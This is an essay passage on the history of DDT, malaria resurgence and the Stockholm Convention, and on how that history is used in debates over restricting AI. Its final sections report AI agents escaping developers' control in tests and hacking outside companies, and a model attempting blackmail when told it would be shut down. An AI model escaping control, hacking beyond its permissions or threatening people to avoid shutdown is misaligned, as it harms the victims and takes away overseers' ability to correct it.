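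Rosenberg's best example was the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal, which stopped spraying DDT in 1996, partly under foreign pressure, and switched to pyrethroid insecticides. Mosquitoes that could survive pyrethroids moved in, and South Africa's reported malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. That year the province went back to DDT, and cases soon fell. This is the clearest case of a country making its malaria worse by giving up DDT, but the rise had a second cause. Malaria parasites had become resistant to the standard drug, and Cohen and colleagues cite a statistical analysis that linked this resistance to the rise in cases. KwaZulu-Natal introduced a better drug in 2001, so the recovery was not due to DDT alone.

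### Did Carson kill millions?

A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler. Commentators who make this charge often cite Sri Lanka. An article from FEE, a free-market foundation, describes how rich countries used the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to press poor ones to drop DDT. It gives Sri Lanka as an example of the resulting disaster, because the country stopped spraying in 1964 and had half a million malaria cases within five years. But the United Nations created UNEP in 1972, so pressure from UNEP could not have led Sri Lanka to stop spraying in 1964.

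Historians have answered the charge at length. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), point out that no worldwide ban existed and that mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT before the United States restricted it. They think free-market groups attacked Carson to discredit environmental regulation in general. David Kinkela's *DDT and the American Century* (2011) treats DDT as a tool of American foreign policy and stresses that its use abroad continued after 1972. Elena Conis's *How to Sell a Poison* (2022) describes how tobacco interests saw defending DDT as a way to embarrass the World Health Organization (WHO), which was preparing a treaty on smoking.

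Carson did not oppose using insecticides against disease, and the global campaign against malaria was winding down before the United States banned DDT. These facts matter more than the motives of some of DDT's defenders, which do not show that they were wrong about malaria.

### A campaign designed to stop spraying

In 1955, WHO's member states adopted the goal of eradicating malaria. The plan depended on a mathematical model of how mosquitoes spread the disease. A mosquito that picks up malaria parasites cannot pass them on until they have matured inside it, which takes about ten days. If nine mosquitoes in ten survive each day, 35 per cent live that long. If spraying cuts daily survival to seven in ten, only 3 per cent do, and they have fewer days left to bite. In the standard model, these two effects together reduce transmission about forty-fold, even if the number of biting mosquitoes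 stays the same. After a few years with almost no transmission, the infected people have recovered or received treatment, and the parasite has died out. In theory, spraying can then stop even though the mosquitoes remain.

Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth (2014), in *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*, explain that WHO's experts were in a hurry because, after the experience with resistance in Greece, they expected DDT to work for only a limited time. They told countries to spray every house in an "attack phase" of about four years, until there was less than one case a year for every 2,000 people. In the "consolidation phase" that followed, health workers would stop spraying and look for the remaining cases. After three years without a locally caught infection, the country could declare malaria eliminated.

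Years before *Silent Spring*, WHO already expected countries to stop using DDT once their malaria campaigns succeeded. WHO's eradication campaign was weakest at finding the last cases, which required a working health service in every district. Randall Packard argues in *The Making of a Tropical Disease* (2007) that the campaign also ignored the poverty, migration and farming practices that had made places malarial. WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969, three years before the American ban on DDT.

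Mainland sub-Saharan Africa, where most malaria deaths occur, was never part of the campaign. *Sixth Africa malaria day in 2006*, an article on African malaria policy, attributes this to the region's mosquitoes, which spread malaria unusually efficiently, the cost, and a shortage of trained staff around the time of independence. Most Africans had never been protected by DDT, so they did not lose that protection in the 1960s and 1970s.

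### Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka came closer to eradicating malaria than almost any other tropical country. The case counts below come from Cohen and colleagues, *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*, *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*, and Wisden, Hewadikaram and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases*. The figures for 1977 and 1982 come from *Mid-Term Evaluation of the Project Loan and Grant Agreement*, written for USAID by Bjorge, Brooks and colleagues (1986).

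| Year | Reported cases | Malaria control at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 2.8 million | DDT spraying spreads across the island |
| 1953 | 91,990 | Spraying continues |
| 1958 | 1,037 | Sri Lanka begins its eradication programme |
| 1963 | 17 | Most spraying stops |
| 1964 | 150 | Spraying resumes only where cases appear |
| 1969 | 537,700 | DDT is back in heavy use, and the first resistant mosquitoes appear |
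| 1975 | 400,700 | Resistance spreads |
| 1977 | 262,460 | Malathion, another insecticide, fully replaces DDT |
| 1982 | 38,000 | Malathion spraying continues |
| 1987 | about 680,000 | Drug-resistant malaria spreads |

Sri Lanka had 17 malaria cases in 1963, only six of them caught in the country. Karunaweera and colleagues write that officials stopped spraying that April, except around jungle areas, though other accounts date the halt to 1964. Officials were following WHO's plan, and *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* adds that they also wanted to prevent resistance. Neither Karunaweera's history nor Wisden's lists environmental objections among the reasons. Sri Lanka had made a similar mistake in 1954, when it cut back spraying because cases were falling and soon had to restore it.

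New cases appeared within months, but the government had grown complacent and, according to *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka*, had disbanded many of its spraying teams. In 1967 infections reached a gem-mining centre and a place of pilgrimage, and travellers carried them across the island.

Resistance to DDT did not start this epidemic. Wisden and colleagues report that official tests in 1967 and 1968 still showed that DDT was the most effective insecticide, and that four centres first detected resistant mosquitoes at the start of 1969. Sri Lanka then used DDT intensively until 1972 and cases fell markedly, so it probably still had some effect. The rise in cases in 1974–75 is a better example of the harm from resistance, because it came after resistant mosquitoes had spread.

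Donors kept supporting Sri Lanka after DDT stopped working there. From 1978 USAID lent the country money for malaria control, and $15.3 million of the first $16 million went on insecticide. Bjorge and colleagues called DDT the ideal chemical for spraying houses because of its cost, effectiveness, safety and smell. They explained that Sri Lanka had needed malathion because mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT. Cases fell sharply with malathion, then rose again. Sri Lanka ended local transmission in 2012 without DDT, using other insecticides, treated bed nets, and quick diagnosis and treatment.

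The epidemic of the late 1960s also killed far fewer people than its size suggests. Estimates range from 500,000 to 1.5 million cases, but Wisden and colleagues give only 58 reported deaths, compared with almost 80,000 in the epidemic of 1934–35. Most patients had *Plasmodium vivax*, a milder parasite than the one that causes most malaria deaths in Africa. Officials may have missed many deaths, but writers who use Sri Lanka's half a million cases to suggest mass death still mislead their readers.

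### Why malaria came back elsewhere

Cohen and colleagues tried to find out whether Sri Lanka was typical. They searched medical databases for reports of malaria returning after control measures had reduced it, and counted only increases that lasted more than one year or season. From 208 reports they identified 75 such resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Two reviewers then sorted every suggested cause, and most resurgences had more than one.

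| Suggested cause | Resurgences (of 75) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker control programme | 68 | 91% |
| Conditions more favourable to malaria, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 | 59% |
| Resistance of any kind | 24 | 32% |
| Mosquitoes resistant to insecticide | 14 | 19% |
| Parasites resistant to drugs | 15 | 20% |

Lack of money was the most common reason for a weaker programme. In India, American aid paid for DDT until the mid-1960s. When the aid ended, the country fell more than 30 per cent short of the insecticide it needed, and cases rose to 6 million by 1976. In one district of western Kenya, spraying with a related insecticide would have cost as much as the entire health budget. Sometimes the reason was political. Zanzibar's president ended a successful programme because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof", and on the main island the share of people infected rose from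 under 5 per cent to 54 per cent in about six years.

These results contradict the claim that environmentalists brought malaria back, since many programmes collapsed for lack of money or attention before anyone restricted DDT. But they also suggest that some of Carson's defenders overstate the role of resistance. Cohen and colleagues note that DDT still partly worked in India despite widespread resistance, and that Madagascar regained control of malaria by reintroducing DDT.

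The review has serious limits. It counted causes that others had proposed and did not test whether they were right. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with a detailed analysis. A small outbreak counted as much as India's millions of cases. The review had no category for donors' opposition to DDT, so a programme that lost its funding for that reason would have been counted as short of money. Resistance and lack of money are also hard to separate, because a country whose mosquitoes survive DDT has to buy a more expensive insecticide.

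Farm spraying made the resistance problem worse. Farmers used far more insecticide than health workers did, and they sprayed the fields and ditches where mosquitoes breed. In 1981 Georganne Chapin and Robert Wasserstrom argued in *Nature* that insecticides on cotton and rice had helped revive malaria in Central America and India. The effect may last a long time. *Discovery of knock-down resistance in the major African malaria vector Anopheles funestus* (2024) describes a resistance gene in mosquitoes from a part of Tanzania that the country's last big campaign to spray houses with DDT did not cover. The researchers suspect that DDT left over from farming is the cause, but they cannot prove it. If farm use spreads resistance, banning DDT on crops helps keep it effective in houses.

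### What the treaty allows

The treaty that Attaran and Maharaj feared became the Stockholm Convention, which governments adopted in 2001 and which took effect in 2004. It now has 186 members. The negotiators listed most of the original chemicals for elimination but put DDT on a separate list for restriction. A country may make or use DDT against disease-carrying insects if it tells the treaty's secretariat, follows WHO's guidelines, and has no safe, effective and affordable alternative locally. Hundreds of scientists had signed an open letter defending this use, and the negotiators accepted their main point.

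WHO had never withdrawn its approval of DDT for spraying houses, as Attaran and Maharaj themselves noted, but for years it did little to promote this use. In September 2006 Arata Kochi, the head of its malaria programme, announced that WHO would again encourage indoor spraying, with DDT as one of the options, in African countries where malaria is constant as well as in places prone to epidemics. In its guidelines, WHO tells countries to check first that local mosquitoes are not resistant.

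Several countries had already gone back to DDT. According to *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control*, South Africa and Zambia did so in 2000, Zimbabwe in 2004 and Mozambique in 2005. Some of the remaining obstacles were domestic. Uganda's High Court, for example, prohibited DDT in 2008. India used 3,413 tonnes in 2007, about 86 per cent of the world total. By 2014 world use had fallen to 3,772 tonnes, 30 per cent less than in 2001.

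India, through a state-owned company, has been the only registered producer of DDT since 2008. UNEP's *Alternatives to DDT* (2024) lists seven African countries that still use it: Botswana, Eswatini, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. India blocked a proposal to end all use by 2020, according to The Pioneer's *Beyond DDT* (2025), and seems to have missed its own target of stopping in 2024. In 2025 the members of the Stockholm Convention agreed that countries relying on DDT might still need it, "but only in very specific settings", according to the convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*. They will review this in 2027. In May 2026 the secretariat brought together the countries still using DDT to discuss a possible phase-out plan.

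### How many deaths?

There has never been a worldwide ban on using DDT against malaria, but foreign pressure to stop using it influenced at least some governments, including South Africa's. It is still disputed how many others gave in, and how many would have kept spraying if nobody had objected.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of DDT restrictions on malaria deaths. A researcher would need to know how many houses went unsprayed because of a restriction, rather than a budget cut or a war, and how many people died as a result. The effect also depends on what replaced DDT. Mexico gave it up in 2000 under an agreement with the United States and Canada, and its malaria cases kept falling. In Africa, drug resistance was driving up malaria deaths in the 1980s and 1990s, so not all of the rise in those decades can be attributed to the lack of DDT.

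Estimates of the lives DDT saved do not solve the problem, and some are absurd. In 1970 a book from the US National Academy of Sciences credited DDT with preventing 500 million malaria deaths in about two decades. That would be 25 million a year, when about 50 million people a year were dying worldwide from all causes. Experts disagree even about Sri Lanka, despite its good records. Langford, in *Health Transition Review*, reports one estimate that spraying produced 42 per cent of the postwar fall in the death rate and another of "something less than half", and notes that a third researcher thought 42 per cent too high.

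Donor pressure against DDT probably led to the most deaths in the 1980s and 1990s, before cheap alternatives were widely available. A donor who refused to pay for DDT in 1990 often left people with nothing as good. Health agencies did not hand out insecticide-treated bed nets on a large scale until after 2000. Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2015 that malaria control had prevented 663 million cases in Africa since 2000, and that nets accounted for 68 per cent of them. Restrictions on farm use may have saved some lives in the 1980s and 1990s by slowing the spread of resistance, but nobody has a reliable figure for those either.

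## How the DDT case is used in arguments about AI

AI-risk advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and should be restricted or slowed, sometimes compare their warnings to Carson's, but they refer to nuclear weapons far more often. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. QOSHE's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), a newspaper-style column, calls AI the most consequential technology since the splitting of the atom. Emilia Javorsky, writing for Gizmodo, acknowledges the nuclear comparison but argues that rules on biotechnology are a better model.

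### A book that wakes the public

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might wipe them out. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian 2015), reported that his supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, which the same magazine had first printed. Both books introduced general readers to ideas that specialists had been discussing, and both became bestsellers. But Carson wrote about a chemical that Americans had been spraying for 17 years and could cite counts of missing robins, while Bostrom wrote about a machine that nobody had built. At the time, AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. Many AI researchers found his views implausible, and one told the press that he worried about the problem as much as he worried about overpopulation on Mars.

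By 2026 AI-risk advocates had more examples to cite. AllMind's *Are we approaching the ‘Silent Spring’ of artificial intelligence?* summarises an opinion article from that year with the same headline. The article described AI models that had escaped from test environments, attempted blackmail and leaked data, and warned that safety controls were falling behind. In AllMind's summary, the comparison with Carson appears only in the headline.

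The ecologist and novelist Nina Munteanu develops the comparison at more length in *The Insidious Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. She credits Carson with asking what a technology does besides its intended job, and with the idea that its makers should have to show it is safe. She likens Vice President JD Vance's speech at a Paris summit in February 2025 to the chemical industry's reply to Carson. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and he warned that regulation could kill the industry. Munteanu's history is imprecise in places. She includes thin eggshells in Carson's warning, although Ratcliffe first described them three years after Carson died.

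Munteanu also distinguishes between false alarms, which lead people to restrict something harmless, and missed alarms, which leave a real danger unrestricted. She says industry concentrates on avoiding false alarms to protect its investments. That is often true, but mistaken restrictions can also harm people outside industry, as when people caught malaria after KwaZulu-Natal stopped spraying houses with DDT.

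Jeffrey Heninger's 2024 essay for AI Impacts, *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, focuses on what became of the environmental movement and doesn't mention Carson or DDT. Heninger writes that AI safety feels to him like environmentalism in the 1960s, when most people had not yet made up their minds. His main advice is to find allies in both political parties. American environmentalists had them in the 1980s but then grew close to the Democrats, which Heninger argues made laws harder to pass without making the cause more popular. He also advises activists to stay out of unrelated disputes, avoid badly drafted bills that are likely to lose, and keep factual claims separate from policy demands.

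The history of DDT supports Heninger's point about parties, since a Democratic president ordered the 1963 report and a Republican administration issued the 1972 ban. Carson's chapter on cancer supports his point about factual claims, because its claims went beyond her evidence and were easy for her critics to attack.

### Delay and manufactured doubt

Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against harmful technology, mentioned Carson at the start of *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (2025), an episode of Your Undivided Attention, the podcast he co-hosts. He used her case as an example of how long societies take to confront an industry's harms (27 years for DDT), and said that AI was moving too fast for the usual delay.

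Harris's guest, Naomi Oreskes, who co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, talked mostly about tobacco and climate change. She explained that a company that would lose an argument about the facts can still gain time by saying the science is unsettled and needs more research. It can also shift the blame. When cigarettes started house fires, she said, the tobacco industry pushed for flame-retardant fabrics instead of changing the cigarette.

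The chemical industry's campaign against Carson had some of these features, but some of the doubt about DDT was honest. Government scientists disagreed about whether DDT went on accumulating in the human body, and researchers are still unsure how much cancer it causes. One of the podcast's hosts said he bristled slightly at the focus on doubt, because honest inquiry depends on doubt. Similarly, someone who doubts that AI will cause human extinction may be protecting an investment or may find the arguments weak, and knowing who pays them does not settle whether they are right.

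### Harm that appears after wide use

In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Miranda Bogen (2026) compares AI to PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, rather than to DDT. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and PFAS spread into raincoats, food packaging, water supplies and people's blood before outside scientists caught up. Bogen also cites Jonathan Zittrain, who likened AI to asbestos, and the documentary-maker Arthur Jones, who likened it to the weedkiller Roundup.

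Bogen thinks some of AI's harms may also build up slowly. An applicant may notice an outright rejection by a hiring program. If the program instead consistently ranks certain applicants a little lower, they lose just as much over time, but it is hard to identify any decision that harmed them.

Her main lesson is that measurements of risk can depend on assumptions. In the 1970s American agencies produced very different estimates of a chemical's danger from the same studies because they extrapolated differently from large doses in animals to small doses in people. Suppose a chemical gives tumours to one mouse in ten, and people receive a thousandth of the dose. If risk falls in proportion to dose, one person in 10,000 will develop a tumour, or 20,000 people in a population of 200 million. If doses below some threshold are harmless, the number may be zero. The mouse study alone cannot show which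 assumption is right.

In 1983 the National Academy of Sciences advised agencies to separate the scientific job of estimating a risk from the political job of deciding what to do about it. Bogen wants the same separation for AI, because otherwise a company that releases a model for commercial reasons can present its decision as a scientific finding that the model is safe. Ruckelshaus made his DDT decision before this advice existed and did both jobs at once. When he called DDT a potential carcinogen, he was partly interpreting the mouse studies and partly judging how much caution they called for.

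Bogen admits the comparison is imperfect. The number of chemicals to regulate is fairly limited, whereas companies keep producing new AI models, and a small change to a model can alter how safe it is. Restrictions on generative AI also raise free speech questions that restrictions on pesticides do not.

The history of DDT resembles slow, cumulative harm more closely than sudden extinction. Bogen's argument therefore also helps people who think the talk of extinction is a distraction. The technology journalist Paris Marx, for example, told Amy Goodman (2026), in *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, that science fiction and delusion were drawing attention away from harms already happening.

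### Precaution in proposals to restrict AI

Proposals to restrict AI often rely on precaution without mentioning DDT. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. A guest article in Business & Finance describes the signatories as following the precautionary principle and notes that no pause followed.

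The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind that letter, went further in October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

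The statement is much closer to the Wingspread version of precaution than to the Rio version. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, and it does not mention what might be lost by waiting. Its requirement for public support, in addition to proof of safety, resembles Carson's argument that people who bear a risk should decide whether to accept it.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI, even without a new treaty. It bases this duty on the precautionary principle in international environmental law and on the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from serious threats as well as to refrain from killing them. The appeal to the precautionary principle is the weak point. The Rio Declaration, which states the principle, is not binding and concerns the environment, and lawyers still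 dispute whether the principle has become binding through custom. The paper also considers whether governments should weigh costs and benefits at all when the possible loss is so large.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, offers one way to decide, called maximin, in which officials compare the worst outcome of each policy and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of allowing a technology is extinction, and the worst result of delaying it is some years of lost medical progress, maximin favours delay. Because the rule leaves out probability, a very improbable disaster could justify banning almost anything. The article therefore limits it to cases with a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, but someone still has to decide which risks qualify.

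Maximin does not always favour restriction either. In a country with severe malaria and no affordable alternative to DDT, the worst result of giving up DDT is an epidemic, so a government following the rule would keep spraying.

### The case for going ahead

Opponents of AI restrictions say that delaying AI also harms people. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, James Broughel expects AI to improve diagnosis, speed up drug discovery, make roads safer and give pupils individual tuition. He complains that people who call for regulation often fail to explain what problem they want to solve or how their remedy would work, which he calls "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, a phrase he takes from William Reilly, a former head of the EPA. He would give the risk of extinction priority if somebody showed that it was large enough. The investor Marc Andreessen went further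 in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

Opponents also argue that resilience protects people better than prohibition. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that nobody can predict most dangers, and that societies become safer by trying things, noticing what goes wrong and recovering. If governments forbid every risky trial, people cannot learn from the results. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. They expect AI to change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and they would rather strengthen defences, such as computer security, than limit who may build powerful models. They warn that such limits would leave AI in a few hands, so a single failure could do more damage.

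*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024) opposes general rules for AI and recommends regulating particular applications case by case. It argues that regulators designed their precautionary methods for an older kind of AI and that these methods suit language models poorly.

Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* (2024) takes a middle position. Because some harms may be irreversible, it recommends small experiments that reveal problems early, and reforms that would make it easier to stop using AI. But experiments help only if somebody acts on the results. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had been studying pesticides in the field for a decade when other officials sprayed DDT against the gypsy moth.

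No prominent opponent of AI restrictions appears to have used malaria as an example in this debate, although it seems an obvious one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute has blamed pressure against DDT for malaria deaths, yet Broughel draws his lessons about extinction from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Andreessen's example of harmful precaution is the opposition to nuclear power. Michael Lind (2026) uses the pandemic instead in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*.

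### How well does the comparison hold?

The evidence of harm is weaker for AI than it was for DDT. By 1972 researchers had measured DDT's damage to birds' eggs, whereas the extinction that AI-risk advocates fear is a forecast. This difference counts against treating the 1972 ban as a precedent for prohibiting superintelligence, because Ruckelshaus relied mainly on damage that had already happened. He also considered an unmeasured cancer risk, but DDT had little remaining benefit on most farms by then.

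In late July 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of the technology company Hugging Face. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies, four in Anthropic's case and one in Meta's. These incidents confirm one step in the argument for catastrophe, that developers can lose control of the systems they are testing. No one has observed the later steps, in which an AI resists all correction and overpowers humanity. The incidents are therefore more like the tumours in mice given DDT than the thin eggshells of wild birds, because they are a good reason to take a larger danger seriously but do not show how large it is.

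AI and DDT differ in how reversible their harms are, and the difference favours more caution about AI. DDT stayed in the environment for decades, but eagles and ospreys recovered once people stopped using it. Nobody could learn from human extinction and try again, so waiting for measured harm makes much less sense for that danger than it did for DDT. Lesser harms from AI are often easier to reverse than pollution, since a company can alter or switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and in that respect a published model resembles a persistent chemical. Delaying AI can also cause irreversible harm, because a system built later would not help a patient who needed a drug it might have discovered sooner.

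The 1972 ban did little harm because substitutes were available. Giving up DDT did more harm in malaria control, where substitutes were often too expensive. The harm from prohibiting superintelligence would likewise depend on whether other tools could do the same tasks. Supporters of the superintelligence statement say that society can have most of the benefits from less powerful AI. If they are right, a prohibition would resemble the 1972 ban on cotton spraying. If curing certain diseases requires a superintelligence, a prohibition would be more like taking DDT away from a malaria programme. Nobody yet knows which comparison is right, because the benefits of superintelligence, like its dangers, are forecasts.

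The DDT restrictions were also narrower than a ban on AI development would be. Ruckelshaus examined DDT use by use and left public health and exports alone, which favors the opponents because it is closer to the case-by-case regulation that the American Enterprise Institute recommends. AI-risk advocates can reply that DDT was harmless until people sprayed it, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might be dangerous before anyone put it to use. The Hugging Face incident, which began in a test, gives that reply some support. But advocates should also expect a narrow rule to have wider effects, as it reportedly did when foreign donors discouraged Mozambique from using DDT.

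Several AI companies say publicly that their products may not be safe, whereas Carson's opponents in the chemical industry insisted that theirs were. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its models had attempted blackmail when told it would be shut down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. In 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a model that engineers with no security training could use to find and exploit unknown software flaws overnight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* reports that the company instead gave a few dozen organisations a version for repairing such flaws. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of powerful models.

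AI companies' warnings about their own products seem to strengthen the case for restriction, because a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate such dangers. Matt Stoller (2026) suggests a possible reason in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*. He argues that the more immediate danger is letting AI companies decide how the government regulates them, and a frightened government may be more willing to let them. Some in the industry also still deny the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* records that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed a proposed Californian safety law as an exercise in "speculative fiction".

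Admitting a danger does not guarantee restraint, either. Craig Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, complains that industry leaders accept the threat, say they must race ahead because China might get there first, and then ask someone to slow everyone down, often in the same interview. Velsicol and Monsanto fought over whether their products were dangerous, but some AI developers have conceded the danger, and their dispute with critics is increasingly about who should stop them.
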